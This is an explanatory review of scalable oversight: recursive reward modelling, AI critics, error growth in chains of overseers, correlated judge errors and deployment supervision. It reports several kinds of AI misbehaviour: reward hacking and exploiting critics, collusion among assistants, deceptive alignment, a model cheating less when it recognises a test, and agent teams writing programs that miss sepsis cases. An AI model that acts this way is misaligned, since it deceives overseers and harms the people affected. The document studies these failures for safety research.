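Xu and colleagues also tried a form of help that, like recursive reward modelling, breaks an evaluation into parts. The AI divided each question into subtasks and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This helped with reading and fact-finding but made no difference to detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks dealt with what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

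The largest of these studies found the clearest signs of deference. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The majority vote of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The group and the model often made different mistakes, so choosing whichever was right on each question would have given 78%.

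The researchers then showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. To discourage deference, they put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling to 61.7%. But when Sonnet's own answer was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The results were similar when Google's Gemini helped with subtasks. People's accuracy at recognising dangerous plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not show that the help caused these changes.

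The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI's own answer was right and when it was wrong. The first two rows cover only questions where the AI was unsure.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Two likely answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
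| Three candidate answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, mostly with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

People with such assistants agreed more often with the AI when it was right, but none of the four kinds of help made them significantly better at catching its mistakes. Catching mistakes is the main reason to involve a person in supervision. However, most of these assistants offered their own answers instead of criticising someone else's. CriticGPT is the only assistant in these experiments that researchers trained by reward modelling specifically to help people judge.

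### Measuring the reward label itself

A reward model learns from labels, so the most important measure is how often assisted judges give the right label. Elasky and colleagues measured this directly, but with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles with known solutions. A stronger model answered each problem and argued for its answer. In some trials, a second instance of the stronger model then agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why. Finally, the weaker model labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

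They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct.

In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. This result is better than in the invented example of the 100 programs, where the critic also caused many false alarms.

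The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. AI judges, too, can become less careful when they have help. Researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges and found that it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

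A single criticism produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. This is encouraging for recursive reward modelling, in which the assistant helps once and does not have to win a debate. But five pairs are too few to establish when a critic will help, and the tasks all had answers that a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues hope the method will also work for tasks such as designing experiments, but they have not tested this.

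### Getting past the critic

None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues said that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without a critic's help but was too expensive. Without such a test, it is unclear how well a critic works once a policy has adapted to it.

Suppose a programming agent makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and its critic catches nine of those kinds, or 90% of all mistakes. Training then removes those nine kinds because they lower the agent's reward. The critic now catches none of the remaining mistakes, although it is as good as before. If the tenth kind also makes programs look better or run faster, training will make it more common.

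Every reward that depends on the critic gives the policy some information about what the critic misses, so the critic would have to find every serious kind of flaw, not just most flaws. A similar problem can occur without updating a model's parameters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which an AI evaluator repeatedly judged another model's output, and its scores kept rising while the true quality of the output fell.

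The usual reply is to train the critic and the policy together, as Leike and colleagues suggested, so that the critic keeps up with the policy's latest mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that alternates between adapting the reward model to the policy's current outputs and adapting the policy to the new reward model, without fresh human labels at every step.

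*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach, in which one model was trained to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, was trained to detect when the first was exploiting them. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. But exploits also spread between tasks. A model trained to game coding tasks became more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

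Joint training can also make a policy's work easier for people to judge. In the talk that described the inconclusive test of critics, Leike reported an OpenAI experiment on school maths problems with three models. One learned to write correct solutions, another learned to write wrong ones, and both learned to convince a third, smaller model that their solutions were correct. The smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the first model's work more accurately and faster. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people's accuracy went down. However, the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

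This experiment depended on knowing the right answers. On harder tasks, nobody has a complete list of the flaws a critic should have found, so nobody can correct it for everything it leaves out. Planted flaws are a partial substitute. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that the current critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and gave them an updated critic twice during the project. This made the bugs noticeably subtler. But planted bugs may differ from the ones a policy produces, and people can only plant the kinds of flaws they think of.

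Training the policy and critic together therefore stops the policy from exploiting a fixed critic, but it doesn't remove the blind spots the critic shares with the people who train it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the policy and the evaluator may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### What developers use in training

Developers often use AI judgements in place of human ones, rather than to help people judge. Elasky and colleagues write that training on tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as creative writing, relies heavily on expert labels, AI ratings or both. They cite the 2025 technical reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

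*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how AI feedback fits into the usual training method. The reward model learns to predict which answer an AI prefers instead of which one a person prefers, and the rest of the training can stay the same. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an influential example, people write a set of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers according to them. AI preferences between answers then provide the training signal. On summarisation and dialogue, AI feedback can match human feedback and costs much less, although it has many of the same problems.

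Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. An AI grader checks the answer against the list. Experts can help write the rubric, which brings human expertise back into the process. However, the grader will not penalise a flaw that the rubric leaves out.

A generative reward model writes a criticism before it gives a score, so one model serves as both critic and reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains such a model on 60,000 human preferences, up to 12,000 of which come with a written human criticism. *EnGRICH* also turns the human criticisms into rubrics that guide training on the other examples. More human criticisms consistently improved the model's judgements, criticisms and rubrics, and even a few thousand helped. The result does not establish that any large developer trains its models this way.

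| Method | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Helps a person to judge the work | Judge the work with help, and judge the help |
| AI feedback | Chooses the better answer | Write the principles |
| Rubrics | Grades the answer against a list | Write or approve the list |
| Generative reward model | Criticises the answer, then scores it | Supply preferences and criticisms for training |

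All four methods use AI to evaluate AI, and a generative reward model produces the same kind of criticism as an assistant. But in recursive reward modelling, a person looks at the criticism and the work together before giving the feedback that trains the next reward model. The other methods leave this step out, so an AI grader's mistakes go straight into the reward.

Leaving people out can make ratings more accurate. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI rater was more accurate than the majority vote of several people, so using the human verdict on every sentence would have lowered overall accuracy by about 7 percentage points. But they wrote in 2025 that people still helped train and evaluate AI raters. They argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become better overall, because human values keep changing and a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings.

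## Whether errors grow from one level to the next

In most of those experiments, an assistant helped with a single judgement. In a chain of agents, an early assistant's mistake could affect every later agent. The induction argument for the whole hierarchy holds only if such errors do not build up, and Leike and colleagues left open whether they do.

### The missing premise

The induction works only if a user with an aligned assistant always trains an aligned successor. But no trained agent is perfect, and Leike and colleagues require only that agents be trusted enough. "Aligned" then has to mean something like "wrong in at most 4% of cases", and the induction depends on the unproved premise that a user whose assistant is within this limit always trains a successor within the same limit.

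Even if each step adds only a little error, the total can become large over many steps. If every step adds two percentage points, the first agent is wrong 2% of the time and the tenth 20%. For the induction to work at any depth, each step must also remove some of the error it inherits.

### A simple model of error growth

An illustrative model makes this precise. Let e(k) be the share of cases in which the agent at level k is wrong, and let

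e(k) = a·e(k−1) + b, with e(0) = 0.

The number b is the error that a level would have even with a flawless assistant, for example because the reward model fits the user's judgements imperfectly. The number a is the share of the assistant's error that carries over to the next agent. With b at 2%, the error develops like this:

| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
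| 2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 4% when a is 0.5. If a is 1.2, the error is about 15% after five levels and keeps growing. Halving b would halve every error in the table, but the errors in the last two columns would still grow with each level.

Several things reduce how much error carries over from one level to the next. A user who checks the assistant's claims will catch some of its mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model learns from many judgements. The assistant may also influence only part of a verdict, so many of its mistakes don't change the verdict.

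Deference and training both increase *a*. Training does so because a policy can learn to make the mistakes its critic misses, which turns a small error in the critic into a large one in the policy. So *a* depends on how hard the policy optimises as well as on how good the assistant is. It probably also differs between levels and between kinds of error, but the model does not include these differences.

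### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme with several levels that OpenAI tried that year. Leike and Christiano managed the team. The model, GPT-3, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the books averaged over 100,000. A program therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

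People compared the model's summaries at each level, and a reward model learned from their choices. To judge a higher-level summary, they read the lower-level summaries it was based on, not the book itself. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the method as a form of recursive reward modelling. Without the lower-level summaries, each judgement of a whole-book summary would have cost over 50 times as much.

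For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were rated much lower than ones written by people. Its whole-book summaries got lower ratings than its work on any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level. Consistent with that explanation, further training on the lowest level generally improved ratings one level up.

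Training on the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor. One possible reason is that the model's inputs at higher levels were summaries written by another version of itself, so those inputs changed whenever the model did.

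Some errors came from the way the program divided the books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Anyone who checked the summary one level up against this one would have found nothing wrong.

These results suggest that *a* was well above zero, but ratings of different tasks cannot be used to estimate it. The models were also weak by current standards, and newer ones can read a whole novel at once.

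### Critiques of critiques

If judging is easier than producing, then judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered a question. Others saw two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. A third group did the same with two critiques, and a fourth with two critiques of critiques.

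Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 83%, then 91%, then 94%, and on English reading from 49% to 58%, then 61%, then 67%. Later participants could use everyone's earlier work, so Wen and colleagues also compared them with majority votes that took equal effort. The best majority vote scored 91% in mathematics and 63% in English. The last stage scored higher in both subjects, but only by two or three of the 64 questions in each.

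The same people then judged the work of Alibaba's Qwen models on harder questions, with the models writing all the earlier stages.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
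| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the models' work helped a lot, but the last stage lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. If each set again had 64 questions, the drops amount to one to three questions, so they may be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that Wen and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. A chain of critiques from that model is most likely to mislead people on the questions it always got wrong.

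When AI models did all the judging, the chains struggled to improve on the first answers. On questions that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters found difficult, its third-stage verdict was right 99% of the time if both critiques it received were right, 52% if one was, and 1% if neither was. Now suppose that 80% of critiques are right, independently of one another. Both will be right 64% of the time, one 32% and neither 4%. The verdict will then be right in

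0.64 × 0.989 + 0.32 × 0.523 + 0.04 × 0.013 = 0.80,

or 80% of cases, the same as the critiques. In terms of the error model, a is close to 1 for this chain. Extra stages pass the error on without correcting it. Both this model and the others that Wen and colleagues tested are small and old, so stronger critics may well do better.

### Calculating the odds for a whole chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed against systems that try to get past them. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

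p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by public Elo ratings of chatbots. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The table gives the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the final system's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's.

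| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate seems to work best, but a judge who guessed at random would win half the time. The chances of success generally fall further as the gap widens.

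Dividing the work into more steps does not always help, because each smaller step is more likely to succeed but all of them must succeed. In a hypothetical game, an overseer beats an equally able opponent 10 times in 11, an advantage of 400 points, and each point of general ability adds one point of ability in the game. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

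Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure makes the whole chain fail. A real chain could do better if later overseers caught earlier mistakes, or worse if one failure made the next more likely. The opponents were also following instructions to cheat and had not been trained against the overseers.

### Chains with few people in them

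Two methods from 2026 let a model judge itself with minimal outside checks. In *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to grade answers against a rubric. Its reward comes from a copy of itself that assesses its reasoning and is updated with the model's new parameters after every training step. The only human check during training is a set of 100 prompts with verified judgements, which don't affect the reward and are used only to decide when to stop.

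At first, both copies answered yes or no to each criterion. The model learned to say yes more often, which also made its copy more likely to approve, so rewards rose while accuracy did not. Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the copy give a score from 0 to 4 instead. The accuracy of a model with 9 billion parameters on the verified set then rose by 12.9 percentage points, and it also improved on separate tests. Later in training, accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising while the copy's scores became less reliable. To choose a stopping point, the researchers therefore combined the two in one measure,

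V = (A + 2(1 − e_C)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e_C is the average error of the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The copy's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and either score can be wrong.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, which trains an agent that hands parts of its task to copies of itself, which can do the same. Before a copy starts, the agent that gave it the work writes a rubric for judging the result. The same model writes the rubric, does the work and grades it. Lyu and colleagues warn that the rubrics and the work could adapt to each other, so that scores rise without the work improving.

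They prevent this by having the agent attempt the same subtask several times, while the environment or an external judge determines which attempts succeeded. The agent earns reward for writing rubrics that rank the successes above the failures. The method raised average performance on two sets of text-based tasks by 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points over strong alternatives. It checks the rubrics against verified outcomes, and no person has to judge anything. This suits a game in which a program can check whether the agent has crafted an object, but there is no such check for a fantasy novel.

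Recursive reward modelling has a person at every level, so it has many more chances to correct an error than these two methods do. But the person's feedback at higher levels depends on the assistants. If the person mostly defers to the assistants, the chain is more like the two methods than it appears.

### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Leike and colleagues suggest that ensembles (groups of agents that do the same job) might dampen errors. If three critics each miss 20% of flaws independently, only 0.8% of flaws will get past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, 20% will still get through.

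Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether the second followed from the first. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

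where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, but Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may sometimes be a reasonable minority view.

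*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on questions with definite answers, in a much larger comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is then less likely to catch the ones that remain.

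AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, partly because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. In a recursive scheme built from copies of one model, every judge has this bias towards the work it assesses.

However, a checker has to be good at checking as well as independent, so using a different model is not always better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the copy that was updated along with the judge was a more useful checker than a frozen copy or a larger external model.

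### Collusion and diffuse responsibility

Collusion differs from correlated error in that an assistant notices the flaw and does not tell the user, whereas in correlated error no agent notices it. Ordinary training discourages collusion, because an assistant earns reward for help that the user values. But an inner-misaligned assistant might give up some reward to help another agent with the same goal. Copies of one model would not need to communicate to do this, since each could work out what the others would do. Adding more copies to an ensemble would not protect against collusion, because they would all make the same choice. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they did not test this.

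Agents can also let problems through without having a hidden goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs low. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

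When Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked in teams, the programs it wrote caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A single agent's behaviour was therefore a poor predictor of a team's behaviour.

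Srinivasan and colleagues then had the agents review each other's work, using a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, or a manager who reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

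The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification. These teams were doing a task themselves rather than helping a person evaluate one, but assistants in recursive reward modelling also have narrow tasks. A critic assigned to check the login code may see a flaw in the payment code and leave it to someone else. The results suggest adding an assistant that is responsible for the whole evaluation.

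### Agents that look for mistakes

Leike and colleagues also suggest training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. This lowers *a* only if the extra agent finds mistakes that the others miss and the user can confirm them. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped in three of five pairs of models. They propose relying on a critic only after checking whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies its claims. In a recursive scheme, developers could repeat this check before adding each level, but they would need tasks with known answers.

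Investigating only suspicious verdicts would take less work. Disagreement between models is one warning sign, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement is weak evidence of correctness. GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Anthropic's models made some of the same errors. A system that calls in a person only when models disagree would miss these shared errors.

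*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for approvals that a panel of AI judges may have reached through shared errors, and sends them to be checked against evidence. The method requires a way to recognise these approvals and evidence to check them against.

### Random human audits

As another safeguard, people can re-examine randomly chosen judgements at every level, with as much time and expertise as they need. Random selection does not depend on an AI system detecting a problem. If 1% of judgements at some level are wrong, an auditor who always recognises a mistake has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 audits.

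Audits could also show whether errors are growing. In the table above, the error at level 3 is 3.5% if a is 0.5 and 7.3% if a is 1.2. With 300 audits per level, the margin of error is about two or three percentage points, so developers could probably tell these cases apart at level 3, though not at level 2. If errors were growing, they could stop adding levels, or improve the assistants before adding more.

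Rare errors are much harder to find. If one judgement in 10,000 approves a program with a disastrous flaw, 300 audits have only a 3% chance of including such a judgement. A policy in training can make such an error common, so audits have to continue throughout training.

An audit can also miss errors if it checks each summary only against the text the model received. Wu and colleagues asked people to judge summaries this way, and at higher levels that text consisted of other summaries. Such an audit would have passed every later summary that repeated the supposed marriage proposal. To find the error, the auditor has to trace the claim back to the novel. Wu and colleagues' method makes this possible for isolated facts because it keeps the summaries from every level. It is less useful for omissions, such as a growing resentment that the novelist conveys through details too small for any chapter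 summary to mention.

Full audits take more work towards the top of the chain. In the earlier example, comparing two novels without help takes 20 hours, so 300 audits would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. That may be acceptable for an important system. But for a task that people cannot judge even with unlimited time, the auditor needs AI assistance too, and the audit may then repeat the error it was supposed to find.

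## Why the scheme also needs shift detection and safe exploration

Audits and better assistants can help keep the reward accurate, but they don't directly address inner misalignment, where the policy learns a different goal. Leike argued in 2022 that this problem needs no separate solution, because if people can still judge the policy's behaviour after its inputs have changed, they can see it pursuing the wrong goal and retrain it. He therefore wanted good evaluation to be combined with a mechanism that detects such changes and another that prevents disasters until the retraining is done.

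### How a policy can learn its own reward function

*What is inner alignment?* starts from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns how to learn. During training, the policy faces a series of new problems, such as unfamiliar mazes, and gets several attempts at each. It keeps its memory between attempts, so it can explore early and use what it finds later. Over many problems, it acquires a learning procedure of its own. Leike calls it the outer policy, and each new maze is an inner problem.

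Leike then removes the rewards from the inner problems. The policy observes the results of its actions but not its score, which the training software calculates after the last attempt and uses to update the policy. To score well, the policy has to infer which results are rewarded, so it needs some internal representation of the reward function. Developers may be unable to find this representation inside a neural network. He calls the policy inner-misaligned if the reward function it represents does not match the desired one on the problems it encounters after training.

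Language models often work under similar conditions. A user who shows a chatbot three worked examples and asks for a fourth gives it no score, so the chatbot has to infer the aim from the examples. Leike also imagines a language model that learns to play new board games from written rules. If players later describe a game in another language, the model may misunderstand what counts as winning and plan skilfully towards the wrong result.

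### The slot machines in numbers

The numbers that Leike's slot machines display, o, determine the reward, r = f(o), where f is the same function for every machine and the policy never sees r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each machine displays two numbers and only the first one matters, so f(o₁, o₂) = o₁. On every training machine, the two numbers happen to be equal. The policy may then learn any function of the form

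f̂(o) = w·o₁ + (1 − w)·o₂,

because all of these give the right value when o₁ = o₂. Say training happens to produce w = 0, so the policy looks only at the second number.

Each problem has two machines and ten pulls. The policy tries each machine once, then uses the other eight pulls on the one it values more.

| | Machine A displays | Machine B displays | Policy prefers | Its total reward | Total with the correct f |
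|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | B | 66 | 66 |
| After the shift | 8, 2 | 1, 9 | B | 17 | 73 |

In training, the policy earns as much as one that learned f correctly, so there is no error for training to correct. After the shift, it still tests both machines sensibly and keeps choosing the one it rates higher, but it earns less than the 45 points expected from pulling levers at random. It did not need to learn f perfectly, because any w above 0.5 would have led it to machine A, but nothing in training favoured a higher w.

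Leike's best real example was a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agents consistently chose the star. Leike concedes that it is in a way unreasonable to expect a policy to infer whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. He worries that a policy can infer the wrong goal and then pursue it competently.

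### From retraining to three requirements

Retraining can repair the slot-machine policy if someone scores its choices on the new machines. The correct score for machine B is 1, while the policy values it at 9 − 8w. These are equal only if w = 1, so in this simplified case a single correct score determines the right function. In this sense, Leike reduces inner misalignment to problems developers already face in getting the reward right.

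The correct score has to come from a trustworthy evaluation of the policy's current behaviour. An old reward model may not provide one, because it is also a neural network trained on the old machines. If it also relies only on the second number, it will score machine B at 9, and retraining will reinforce the mistake. New human judgements, with help from assistants where needed, can correct both models.

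Developers also have to know when they need fresh judgements, so Leike asks for detection of distribution shift. Suppose people check one problem in 1,000 at random. After an unnoticed shift, the policy will play about 1,000 problems before the first check and earn 56 points too few on each. An alarm that went off the first time a machine displayed two different numbers would prompt a check at once. A real detector has to work even though its designers don't know in advance what will change.

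Even an immediate alarm is too late if a single action does permanent damage. For example, a new machine might deduct a million points from the player when anyone pulls its lever. A policy that tries every lever once to see what the machine displays would lose the million points before anyone could retrain it. Leike therefore requires safe exploration in high-stakes environments, so that the policy avoids unsafe states until developers have updated it.

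The reduction is useful because work on these three problems also helps with other failures, but it is only as good as the solutions to the three problems.

### Supervision after deployment

Developers usually train a model and then release it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that in the long run they should drop this distinction and keep evaluating and supervising their systems after release.

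Leike accepted some reliance on generalisation, since a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged. This is fairly safe if people judge a random sample of all the tasks the policy performs, because the unjudged tasks are then of the same kinds as the judged ones. Assuming that a model will generalise to new kinds of task is much riskier. InstructGPT generalised impressively to instructions in foreign languages, but Leike did not consider past success a good enough reason to stop checking. Developers who rely on generalisation without evaluating the results are "flying blind", since they cannot tell when it stops working. He wanted highly capable systems to "always have some probability of being supervised".

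How much supervision this takes depends on how fast the inputs change, and the system itself may change them. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for reaching high-scoring situations, so it also rewards the policy for making them more common. Leike's standard example is a recommender system that raises engagement by attracting users who are easier to engage. His board-game model might use toxic language that drives some players away. If the remaining players prefer games whose winning conditions the model gets wrong, the model would have caused its own inner misalignment.

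A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose that each week, inputs of a kind the reward model has never seen replace a share s of the existing ones, and that developers update the reward model every T weeks. Just before an update, the unfamiliar share is

1 − (1 − s)^T.

With s at 10% and an update every four weeks, this is 34%. If the policy changes its surroundings three times as fast, it is 76%. The policy is also trained to reach situations with high scores, including any that the reward model overrates, so the new inputs are not a random sample. Leike cites the Atari agents that learned to exploit a frozen reward model as a warning about slow updates. Developers who cannot update the reward model faster could instead limit how fast the policy changes its surroundings, for example by releasing it to fewer users between updates.

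### When supervision is itself the shift

The agents that ran to the yellow star made a visible mistake. A policy might instead behave well in training so that training doesn't change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They argued that the policy must have a goal that extends beyond the current training update, understand that training is selecting for something else, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

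The slot machines can represent this case with one more number, c, which is 1 if someone is going to score the problem and 0 otherwise. A deceptive policy values a machine at

f̂(o) = c·o₁ + (1 − c)·o₂.

Whenever someone scores the policy's choices, c is 1 and f̂ is identical to f, so the policy earns full reward and retraining has nothing to correct. The policy goes wrong only when c is 0, and any attempt to score it in that situation changes c to 1. Leike's argument is valid, but it assumes a reward function that people can trust on the new inputs. That assumption fails here because people cannot apply the function without changing the inputs.

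A deceptive policy would not have to recognise supervision perfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of supervised tasks, mistakes 10% of unsupervised tasks for supervised ones, and misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is checking. It would then misbehave in 10% of supervised tasks and 90% of unsupervised ones. People would probably notice the misbehaviour in supervised tasks and retrain the policy. But the policy could then improve its reward either by behaving better or by recognising supervision more reliably, and people could not tell which had happened from the supervised tasks alone.

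One reply is for developers to record everything and choose which tasks to judge only after the policy has finished them, so that nothing in the policy's inputs can reveal the choice. This fits Leike's demand that every task have some chance of supervision, and it removes c from the example. But it requires complete records that people can interpret, and people judge the tasks only after any harm has happened. Developers would also still need artificial tests for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and a policy may recognise those tests.

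### Models that recognise tests and reason about training

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that one recent Anthropic model does. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted models to take a dishonest shortcut, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a larger set of such tasks, yet it exploited a flaw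 in an ordinary programming benchmark. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the results are what one would expect if tests made a model look more honest than it is.

Developers' own measurements are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes Anthropic for measuring how often awareness occurred but barely estimating what difference it made. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. Without knowing whether the choices became better or worse, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

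Closer monitoring during real use would reduce the dependence on tests. The monitor is often another AI model, which reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. This also weakens the plan to judge recorded tasks later, which depends on records that reveal what the agent was doing.

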